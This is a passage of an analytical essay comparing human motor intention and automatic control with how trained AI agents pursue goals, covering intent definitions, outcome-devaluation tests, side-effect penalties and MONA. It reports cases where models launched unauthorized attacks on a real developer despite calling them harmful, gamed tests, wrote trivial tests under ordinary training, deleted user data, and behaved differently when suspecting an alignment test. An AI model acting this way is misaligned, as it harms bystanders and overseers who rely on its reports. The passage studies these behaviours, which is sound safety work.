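In a 1998 experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, people moved a stylus to a target and could see its path only as a line on a screen. The researchers had secretly bent the line. When the distortion was small, people corrected for it automatically and reported that their hand had gone straight to the target. The motor state that guided the hand therefore conflicted with what they believed about its path. They weren't aware of the conflict, and nobody would call them irrational for it.

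Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that their use of "intention" is unusual but deny that this causes problems. They argue that motor intentions start out consistent with a person's plans because proximal intentions constrain them, and that the three levels of monitoring normally catch any discrepancy that develops later. Brozzo proposes reserving "motor intention" for the descriptions a person can become aware of. The people in the experiment knew they were reaching towards the target, and their motor systems also represented this.

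The choice of word matters less than the claim that the levels normally stay consistent, which experiments can test.

### Correcting a reach before noticing why

In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) asked people to reach for an object that sometimes shifted just as the hand set off. When it shifted, they had to grasp it in its new place and say "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the change. On these trials the hand reached its peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds, rather than the 120 it took when the object stayed still. The researchers took this earlier peak as the start of the correction. The "Tah!" came 420 milliseconds after the shift, more than 300 milliseconds after the peak.

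Doing two things at once did not cause the delay. The hand's correction came just as early when people didn't have to speak, and their spoken response came just as late when they didn't have to reach. Producing a syllable takes time, so people may have noticed the shift somewhat before they said so.

In this case, the automatic correction helped people do what they intended. In 2000, Pisella and colleagues put the correction and the intention in conflict by telling one group to stop their hand if the target jumped. Some people followed the target to its new position anyway, then expressed strong frustration. Mylopoulos, in *The Modularity of the Motor System*, points out that this happened only in movements that took less than 300 milliseconds, and that people managed to stop in slower ones. The corrections may therefore show only that an intention needs time to take effect.

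### When adaptation works against the goal

Lack of time cannot explain the results of *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006). People turned their wrists to move a cursor, and had to hit one of eight targets spaced 45° apart around a circle. A computer then rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise. After people had missed twice by about 45°, the researchers explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next target clockwise.

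This worked at once, and the cursor went almost exactly to the correct target. But as people kept using the strategy, the cursor drifted away from that target and towards the one they were aiming at, even though the strategy exactly cancelled the rotation.

The cause was motor adaptation, an automatic process that recalibrates movements when their results are not as expected. It responds mainly to the **sensory prediction error**, the gap between where the cursor goes and where the movement was expected to send it. But the person cares about the **task error**, the gap between the cursor and the correct target.

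Suppose adaptation has turned the hand a further *a* degrees clockwise from the direction of aim. The person aims 45° clockwise of the correct target, so the hand goes to 45 + *a*. The rotation takes away 45, and the cursor lands at *a*. The errors are therefore

task error = a

prediction error = 45 − a

| Adaptation | Hand goes to | Cursor lands at | Prediction error | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
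| 0° | 45° | 0° | 45° | 0° |
| 10° | 55° | 10° | 35° | 10° |
| 20° | 65° | 20° | 25° | 20° |
| 45° | 90° | 45° | 0° | 45° |

Each degree that adaptation removed from the prediction error added a degree to the task error. Adaptation was functioning normally, but reducing the prediction error now worked against the person's goal.

People with the strategy learned about 42% of the 45° rotation, compared with 70% in a group that received no strategy and aimed at the correct target. The two groups adapted at similar rates early on, but with only 18 people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

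Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers switched off the rotation and told the strategy group to aim straight at the correct target, the cursor at first missed by 18.5°, as if the hand were still compensating. When the same people aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they could stop immediately and showed no after-effect, so the strategy alone had not caused it. In interviews afterwards, everyone in the group described frustration at getting worse, and none understood what kind of error they were making.

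The automatic process did follow one of the person's intentions. People aimed at the neighbouring target only as a means of hitting the correct one, but adaptation brought the cursor towards the place where they aimed. Consistent with this, a later study by Day and colleagues, which Shepherd describes, found that adaptation was strongest around the direction in which each person most often aimed, not the direction in which the hand moved. In everyday life, people nearly always aim at what they want to hit, so the difference between the aim and the goal rarely matters.

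Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, repeated the experiment with 320 trials instead of 80. The drift appeared again, but by the end people had almost eliminated their errors, and some said they had changed their aim to counteract the drift. This partly supports Mylopoulos and Pacherie's claim that the higher levels catch discrepancies, though here it took many trials. Shepherd also sees the result as evidence against deferral, since people were overriding their motor systems.

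People can't always find a way to compensate. Mylopoulos describes a 2021 experiment by Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith in which the computer mirrored the cursor's movement, swapping left and right. If the hand drifted slightly to the left of a target on the mirror's axis, the cursor appeared to the right, and the automatic correction pushed the hand further left. The errors grew from trial to trial, even in a group that the researchers told to bring the cursor through the target and allowed to use any strategy.

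Mylopoulos explains these results by proposing that the motor system takes an intention as input, so people can decide where to aim, but has no access to their other beliefs while it computes a movement. The people in Mazzoni and Krakauer's study knew exactly how the cursor was rotated, and this knowledge helped them choose a direction but couldn't stop the adaptation.

Later studies give reason to doubt that the automatic process ignores success. A review that Shepherd quotes calls implicit recalibration "completely insensitive to task success", but *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that task errors drive both automatic adaptation and deliberate re-aiming, so the two compete. If so, a good strategy can reduce automatic adaptation by leaving less error for it to correct.

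Explicit and implicit processes may not have entirely separate roles either. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) assigns reaching the goal to explicit processes and accurate execution to implicit ones. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (2026) reports that an implicit process also helps to select the action, which means that a process outside awareness can influence where people aim. To test for this, the researchers showed people the result of each movement 1.5 seconds late, which almost eliminates ordinary recalibration, and changed the rotation gradually so that no fixed strategy would work well.

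Implicit adaptation handles only part of the task, even after more practice. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five days in a row, and the implicit part still levelled off.

### Does skill become automatic?

Many people expect a skill to require less thought as a person gets better at it. In 1967, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages of learning a skill, the last of which is fully automatic. Thought helps a beginner work out what to do, but it is slow and can handle only a little at a time. With practice, fast automatic processes take over. Typists who no longer know which hand types which letter fit this account well.

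Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, defend a different theory, Mesh, according to which thinking about the task also becomes faster and more specialized with practice, and continues to work alongside automatic processes. Their evidence comes from a field study in which Christensen was the learner. He had ridden mountain bikes for several years with a beginner's technique. Bicknell, a highly experienced rider, coached him through major changes in technique, and Christensen also changed bikes.

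Christensen coped better with rocky slopes and logs on his bike than the classical picture would suggest. The paper argues that his adjustments were too large for automatic processes and too quick for thought as psychologists usually conceive it. It suggests that he understood cause and effect on a bike, so he could work out new strategies as he rode. At one point he thought he was using a technique correctly, but Bicknell noticed that he was not. The study shows how such problem solving might work, but it is weak evidence for a general theory because it followed only one rider, who was also one of its authors.

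The balance between intention and automatic control probably depends on the skill. Christensen and Bicknell contrast high jumping with competition bouldering. In high jumping, the task is always the same, and one technique has dominated since the late 1960s. In competition bouldering, climbers have four minutes to inspect a wall they have never seen, so they can't have practised a solution to it. At the 2021 World Championships, climbers solved one problem in six different ways.

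Fridland also argues for continued control, and Shepherd quotes the claim that motor control in skill is "intelligent all the way down". Fridland holds that even the automatic parts of a skill need renewed attention in practice if the person is to keep improving. Some people with damage to the front of the brain can't help using a glass or a hairbrush when they see one. If expertise were only surroundings triggering practised movements, it would resemble this disorder. Experts who report that an action felt effortless may still have had a plan that they didn't need to correct.

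Much of this disagreement concerns different levels of the same action. A typist can lose access to the individual keystrokes and still choose every word. The remaining dispute is about how much an expert thinks about technique and strategy while performing. Christensen and Bicknell say that Bratman's account, in which people mostly stop evaluating an intention once they form it, suits familiar, low-stakes errands. A rider on a rocky descent learns more about the danger on the way down and may have to change the plan or abandon it. This requires the kind of check that Pacherie assigns to the distal level, but the rider has to make it faster than the word "distal" suggests.

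## Whether learned agents divide intention from automatic control

When someone reaches for a cup, the person intends to pick it up and the motor system fills in the movement. Trained agents also reach the same outcome by varied means, but that alone doesn't show that they have the same division. For the human description to fit an agent, four things would have to be true:

- Something in the agent represents an outcome, and the agent acts as it does because of that outcome.
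- News about the outcome changes what the agent does, even in a situation it has never practised.
- A separate process settles the details of the action, and the agent can neither report nor choose them.
- Whatever represents the outcome can start, steer and stop that process.

People meet these conditions only roughly, since automatic adaptation can work against an aim that a person fully understands. An agent could therefore fail to meet them fully and still be similar enough to people for the comparison to be useful.

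### Telling an intended outcome from a side effect

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, or act because of it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent as the one it chose, were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Suppose the insurance pays 10,000, the garage is worth 4,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire is then worth 6,000 to him. Here is what he would gain by leaving the garage alone if something else brought about the results:

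| Guaranteed without the fire | Bob's gain if he does nothing | As good as the fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no |
| The insurance payment | 10,000 | yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | 0 | no |
| Both | 10,000 | yes |

Bob intends to collect the insurance, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the money came anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn. The last row passes only because it includes the insurance, so the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that is enough. In symbols, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes Y if it could have followed another policy π̂ such that

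E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. U is the agent's utility, or how good the result is by the agent's own standard, and E is the average over chance. The definition uses sets because agents can have several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and any one of these alone would not be enough. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation.

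The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

It implies that an agent whose utility is the reward for megabytes freed intends to destroy the recordings. Wiping everything earns 650 and clearing only the build files earns 400, but clearing only the build files would also earn 650 if the recordings were going to vanish anyway. With the pass-or-fail reward, losing the recordings adds nothing, so the loss is a side effect. A misspecified reward can therefore make an agent intend damage that the programmer would call a side effect.

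### Fixing the outcome and watching the agent

Nobody can look up the utility of a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour.

The CoinRun agent ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course, so by the same test they did intend to get it. However, the first agent's result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, because a full test would have to fix every combination of outcomes.

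Ward and colleagues also applied their test to the language model GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because the advice changed, getting the user to seek help counts as intended under the test.

The test worked less well in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that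 the user would know how to make C-4.

The behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent finds the best policy in every altered environment and changes policy only when it gains from the change. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately. The test is also easy to pass, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat passes because it switches off the boiler if a stove has already warmed the room. An agent can pass without a separate process that fills in the details.

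### Side effects the agent foresaw

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law, which recognizes several grades of intent. A person directly intends a result by aiming at it, however unlikely success is. An assassin who fires from too far away and happens to hit has still directly intended to shoot the victim. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knows are practically certain if the plan succeeds, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. Below these come recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence.

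Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. Oblique intent may matter more for agents, because Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else. Suppose a coding agent reads the list of ignored files and then runs `git clean -fdx`. It has the information that the command will delete the password file, and a person in its position would obliquely intend the loss. A person who hadn't read the list would be reckless or negligent at most. The PocketOS agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would stay within the test environment, which would be close to recklessness.

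These grades depend on what the agent foresaw. Ashton points out that foresight could be easier to check in an algorithm than in a person, if the algorithm makes explicit predictions. Many algorithms don't. A **model-based** agent plans by using a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. A **model-free** agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without learning to predict their effects on its surroundings.

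*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that model-free agents can have intentions even though they don't plan. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, effortful thinking. A trained model-free agent resembles System 1 because it responds to each state without reflecting. Philosophers often accept that people's habitual acts are intentional, so Ashton and Franklin see no reason to make planning a requirement for intention.

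They use a shorter definition of Ashton's, by which an agent intends a result if the result is its goal, it could have acted otherwise, and its action foreseeably caused the result. The reward supplies the goal. Foresight is harder to establish because the agent predicts nothing about the world, so they suggest a test based on disappointment. Under this test, an agent intends the effects whose absence would make it judge its action a failure. Many agents have a component that estimates future reward, and a drop in that estimate could serve as disappointment.

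This test fails for the CoinRun agent because its actor and critic imply different intentions. The actor walked away from the spot that the critic rated highest, so the walk was a failure if we judge by the critic's estimates, but what the agent intended if we judge by the actor's behaviour.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. This concession places much of the purpose in the agent's history, whereas a person's intention is present during the act and can stop the act. They also warn that psychologists dispute the division between System 1 and System 2 even for people.

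### Two players who make the same moves

The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One uses the minimax algorithm, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best worst-case result. The other has a table that lists a move for every position. The table is fairly small, with at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, because each of the nine squares can only be empty, X or O.

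If both programs break ties in the same way, an observer cannot tell them apart from any number of ordinary games. But suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses, and X holds the top-left and top-middle squares with the top-right square free. The table still gives the top-right square, which now loses at once, while the minimax player takes the rules as an input and so plays somewhere else.

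The essay concludes that a goal is a useful description if it predicts behaviour in new situations. "Trying to win" predicts what the minimax player does under the new rules but not what the other program does. A reader replied that a goal-directed process may have produced the table, for example if a programmer ran minimax on every position. That is plausible, and the same is true of Ashton and Franklin's model-free agent. Someone's purpose would explain why the table contains good moves, but nothing revises those moves when the rules change.

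Trained networks usually fall between these extremes. A network that plays a complex game can't store every position, so it has to generalize, though the patterns it learns may have little to do with winning. A language model can respond to the new rule in its prompt, but its training data may have covered reversed tic-tac-toe, so a good move could come from memory.

### Taking away the value of the outcome

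Animal psychologists had the same problem with rats, and in the early 1980s they developed a test called **outcome devaluation**. A rat learns to press a lever for sweet pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for instance by giving the rat a drug that makes it sick after it eats them. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about pressing. If it presses less, its pressing depended on the value of the pellets, and psychologists call the action goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, they call the action a habit. Long practice can turn goal-directed actions into habits.

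An experimenter could do the same with a trained agent. Suppose the left lever gives pellets worth 1 and the right lever gives water worth 0.6, and the experimenter then sets the value of pellets to 0:

| Agent | Value of left lever | Value of right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | 1 | 0.6 | left |
| Model-free, after the change | 1 | 0.6 | left |
| Model-based, after the change | 0 | 0.6 | right |

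The model-free agent stored the number 1 for the left lever during training, and that number doesn't change until the agent presses the lever again and gets nothing of value. The model-based agent stored the fact that the left lever gives pellets, so it can work out the lever's new value without pressing it again.

The devaluation test can give a false pass. If an agent was sometimes full during training and could observe this, even a model-free agent would have learned to leave the lever alone when full. It would pass by using a learned response to being full, just as a larger lookup table can handle a reversed rule if it has entries for it. The experimenter therefore has to change the outcome's value in a way that never came up in training.

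That is hard to guarantee for language models, whose training text describes many situations, probably including this experiment. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examine the same difficulty in research that describes models as anxious or addicted. They audited 43 studies, and none had ruled out that the model was simply continuing its training text. They propose checking for this by asking models from other developers to predict the result. In one well-known study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about trauma and less so after a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the study can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a good guess about what people would answer.

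Schulz and Scheuber put more trust in states that arise from what happens when the agent acts. A devaluation test could use a coding agent trained on nearly full disks, where builds succeeded only after it had cleared the cache. The experimenter gives the agent an almost empty disk, lets it see how much space there is, and checks whether it still clears the cache first. Freeing space now has no value, so an agent that keeps clearing the cache has something like a habit.

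Behaviour may still not settle the matter. Schulz and Scheuber recall that for decades two theories explained equally well why animals stop trying to escape shocks they once could not control. One held that the animals had learned that they were helpless, and the other that passivity is the default, which animals with control learn to suppress. Researchers decided between them by switching off part of the brain in rats that did have control. These rats later became as passive as rats that never had control, which only the second theory predicted.

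Recent experiments on language models resemble the devaluation test, but they don't take a practised action and remove the value of its outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies what success will bring, such as lives saved in one country or another, and has blind judges compare the quality of the work. It reports a gap between the models' preferences and their work, which could mean that these outcomes don't drive the work or that the models already do their best whatever is at stake. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives agents many equivalent tools and silently changes which ones work. Sticking with a broken tool looks like a habit, but the test changes only whether the action works and leaves the outcome as desirable as before.

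*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines whether the network's internal activity carries information about the goal before and after the model reasons. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) repeats an experiment by Edward Tolman, whose rats learned about a maze before it contained any food. Models that first explored without rewards did slightly better than models trained with rewards throughout. However, the larger of two models did worse than before on some tests. Learning without reward also doesn't show that an agent consults what it learned when it acts.

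### Agents with the division built in

Designers can also build the division into an agent. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, simulate people in a virtual home with one controller for habits, another for goals, and an arbiter that chooses between them. The arbiter scores each action as

score = w × (value for the goal) + (1 − w) × (strength of the habit)

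and lowers the weight w when the simulated person is tired or stressed. Suppose one action has a goal value of 0.9 and no habit behind it, and another has a goal value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.9. With w at 0.8, the useful action wins by 0.72 to 0.34. With w at 0.4, the habit wins by 0.62 to 0.36.

In *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), habits and goals share one low-level network that produces movements. This network receives a small variable called "intention", which depends on a goal in the goal-directed mode but not in the habitual mode. This is close to the picture of a person whose intentions and habits use the same motor skills.

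Both designs show that a machine can have layered control. They are weak evidence about ordinary language models, which have no built-in separate parts for habits and goals and would have to develop such a division in training.

### How a model adds and how it describes adding

Researchers at Anthropic found some evidence that a model cannot report certain details of its own computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

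This resembles the skilled typists who could not tell which hand typed which letter. The typists knew that they found the question hard, however, whereas the model gave a fluent but wrong account. This is probably because it learned to add by practising on sums and to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in training required the two to match. People also give confident false accounts of how they did something, so this doesn't count against the analogy. But a model could learn to explain its own aims in the same way, which is a reason to be careful with anything it writes about them.

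### Acting against a separate judgement

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model took unauthorized action against people who were not involved. In the most serious case, it targeted a software developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, and notes that internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

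In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case in a simulation, starting just before the act. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, with up to 16 added statements that suggested or said outright that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the task.

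After about four added statements, the model usually answered that the act would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it still carried out the act. With all 16 statements, it did so in 25 of 25 runs. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Giving the model the facts changed its answers but not its actions, while a plain prohibition changed its actions in most runs. This is a mixed result by the conditions at the start of this section. The prohibition could stop the act, but the model did not draw the same conclusion from the facts while working as it did when answering questions.

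The experiment doesn't show weakness of will, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while thinking that it is a bad idea, because the model gave its judgement in a separate run and may not have made it while acting. When models went ahead, they mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the developer was a simulated part of the exercise. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped complete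 tasks, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

Six of the seven models compared frequently went ahead in situations where they answered that the act would harm a real person, while Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question, since it was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the developer was real. Opus 5.5 wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary work.

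In the experiments on reaching, people who followed a jumping target against instructions failed to stop only in movements that lasted less than 300 milliseconds. By contrast, the model had up to 50 turns and wrote out its reasoning, so lack of time can't explain why its judgement had no effect.

### Does more reasoning make gaming deliberate?

Models gamed tests somewhat more often at high reasoning effort than at low, with exceptions. Whether that makes the gaming deliberate depends on what "deliberate" means. It could mean that the act resulted from extended thought. The results suggest that reasoning does contribute to the gaming, since a reflex would be just as common at low effort.

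But more reasoning may simply turn up more shortcuts. A minimax player that looks further ahead finds more ways to win, but we wouldn't call it devious. When people call cheating deliberate, they usually mean that the cheater considered whether to do it and could have decided against it. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the model's reasons, for instance by inserting an objection into its written reasoning, and see whether its action changed. The replay study did something similar with the summary, and the objections made no difference unless they were prohibitions. The models in that study were already reasoning at or near their highest setting.

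The effort results therefore show that the gaming depends on reasoning. Calling it deliberate in the sense that matters for blame would require evidence that the reasoning could have led the model to refrain.

### The case for the analogy

Language-model agents have something like layers. A user gives an instruction, the agent writes a plan and then commands to carry it out, and the network produces each command a few characters at a time. If a command fails, the agent often keeps the plan and tries another command, much as a person's hand can still reach its target when something pushes the elbow aside.

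The lower layers are also partly hidden, as the addition example shows. Asking an agent why it wrote a search pattern in a particular way may be no more informative than asking a typist about a keystroke. The user's instruction does not determine such details either, just as an intention to pick up a cup does not determine the angle of the wrist. On this view, people who expect an agent's stated plan to account for every detail of its actions hold it to a stricter standard than they would a person.

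### The case against it

Decisions made by the lower layer can have far more serious consequences in a machine than in a person. An automatic correction of the hand changes where a finger lands by a few centimetres. For a coding agent, the corresponding detail may be whether a command contains a lowercase or uppercase X, which can determine whether someone's notes are deleted. People can leave details to their motor systems partly because an arm has a limited reach, whereas a command on a shared server has no such limit unless someone sets one.

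A typist's habits also come from practising something they wanted to do, whereas the agent's come from a reward that its developer chose and may serve no goal that the agent has now. People don't choose their upbringing or what they find pleasant either, which weakens this objection. But a person who notices a bad habit can often practise their way out of it, while an agent with fixed weights depends on the developer to retrain it.

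The most serious doubt is whether written reasoning can play the part of intention, as the division would require. On Mylopoulos's account, people who understood the rotated cursor still adapted to it because their motor systems had no access to what they knew. A language model has no such barrier, because the network can read everything in its context, including the facts about the developer, each time it produces a word. If Mythos 5 ignored those facts while it worked, the cause is probably what it learned to do with them. Written reasoning may sometimes guide an agent's acts and sometimes only accompany or excuse them, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which.

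The analogy is therefore most useful for explaining why a model may be unable to report the details of what it did. It is least reliable as a reason to treat a model's stated intention as what controls its actions, which is how people most want to use it.

### Who is responsible

Criminal law sometimes excuses people who acted without awareness, such as sleepwalkers, because they could not have done otherwise at the time. That reason would not cover the owner of an agent whose harmful act was automatic in this sense, because the owner consciously decided what the agent could access.

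Ashton describes a gap in the law. If owners intend an algorithm to commit what would be a crime, they are guilty in the same way as someone who uses any other tool. If the algorithm learned the behaviour by itself, they may have been negligent, but it is harder to show that they intended it. A court also can't easily treat them as accessories because, in law, an algorithm can't commit a crime. Ashton argues that a working definition of machine intent would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their algorithm was aiming at.

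Some wrongs also depend on intent by definition. Deception usually requires intending someone to believe something false, and Ashton and Franklin point out that rules that depend on intent become unenforceable if nobody will attribute intent to an algorithm. Intent matters much less for accidents like the loss of the PocketOS database. The customers lost their bookings whatever went on inside the agent, and the people who issued the access token and designed the delete command could have limited the damage without determining what the agent intended.

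### Predicting what an agent will do

The distinction matters for predicting what an agent will do, even if the human terms fit badly. If an agent's behaviour depends on an outcome, the best predictor of what it will do in a new situation is which action would produce that outcome. If its behaviour depends on habit, the best predictor is what earned reward in similar situations during training. The tic-tac-toe players show that these two predictions can differ greatly after a single rule change.

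A model's answers about what it would or should do are a third guide, but for Mythos 5 they were a poor one, and its reasons for stopping were more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to complete an unauthorized attack in 60% of its runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5, which tried in 1% of runs, mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. If those reasons are accurate, making attacks easier would lead Mythos 5 to attempt them more often but would not have that effect on Opus 5.

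A developer who wants to know whether an agent will keep to a limit should therefore watch it work under that limit in varied situations rather than rely on asking it. But observation is becoming less reliable. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but much more often with newer Claude models, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently when it believes the work is real.

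## Ways to constrain the means and what they cost

A developer who finds an agent getting results by unwanted means can penalize side effects, reward individual steps, show the agent examples, repair the tests or reword the training prompts. Each method makes some means less likely, but it is also another specification, so it can have gaps and can rule out means the developer would have welcomed.

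### Penalties for side effects

A designer can penalize an agent for trampling flowers only if they think of flowers in advance. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that cover side effects in general. These penalties compare the situation the agent has produced with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

**Relative reachability**, which Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed, charges the agent for putting states out of reach:

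d = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum is over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x, where 0 means it can't get there. The agent maximizes its task reward minus βd, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

The project folder from the start of the report makes a small example. Build files, settings file and notes can each be present or absent, which gives eight states. Suppose the agent can delete anything and can recompile the build files, but can't recreate the password or the notes. If R is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest, and the task reward is 1 for a folder without build files, the results with β = 1 are:

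| Action | States still in reach | Penalty d | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| `make clean` | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| `git clean -fdX` | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `git clean -fdx` | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without the penalty, all three commands earn 1. With it, `make clean` wins, although nobody told the agent that passwords or notes matter.

But the penalty applies to irreversible changes even when the user wants them. If the user asks the agent to delete the notes, deleting them earns 1 − 0.5β, so with β above 2 the agent does better by ignoring the request. Counting states is also impractical outside toy examples, since a folder with 40 files has about a trillion combinations of present and absent files. Real agents would need an approximation.

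**Attainable utility preservation**, which Turner and colleagues proposed, looks at what the agent could still achieve. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, which can be random, and charges the agent for changing its ability to pursue them:

penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary goals in the folder are reading the notes, logging in and running the program. Each is worth 1 if the agent can do it at once and 0.9 if it must recompile first. `make clean` changes only the last value, by 0.1, so its penalty is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03. `git clean -fdx` changes the three values by 1, 1 and 0.1, so its penalty is 2.1 / 3, or 0.7.

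Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalizes gains. An agent that picks up a powerful access token, as the PocketOS agent did, can achieve much more on many auxiliary goals, so the formula penalizes the agent even before it uses the token. Relative reachability ignores gains. However, attainable utility preservation also penalizes an agent for installing a tool it needs for its job.

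The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, and may undo a colleague's edit. If the baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

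Researchers have tested these penalties mainly in small simulated worlds, but it is easier to show whether language models need them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on a text version of a box-pushing puzzle in which some pushes are irreversible. A hidden score, which the models weren't told about, measured how well they avoided such side effects. All four models scored between 6.4 and 9.5 points lower on it than on the visible reward, out of a maximum of about 45. The study didn't test a side-effect penalty.

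### Rewarding the steps

A designer can also reward the process, for instance by rating each step of a solution. Step-by-step rewards may not be enough, because an agent can still choose a poor step now to make a later reward easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action for its effect on the whole return. At step i, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) picks the action that maximizes only

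rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. Suppose any correct set of tests earns 0.8, and the program then earns 0.5 for passing half of a thorough set or 1.0 for passing all of a trivial one. Ignoring the discount, ordinary training rewards the test-writing step with the sum, which is 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones. MONA counts only the 0.8 in both cases. This removes the incentive to write trivial tests but adds none to write thorough ones,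 so the model's existing habits can determine which it writes.

Both training methods used the same reward function and differed only in how far ahead they optimized. Across ten runs of each, the model with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward than the other model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

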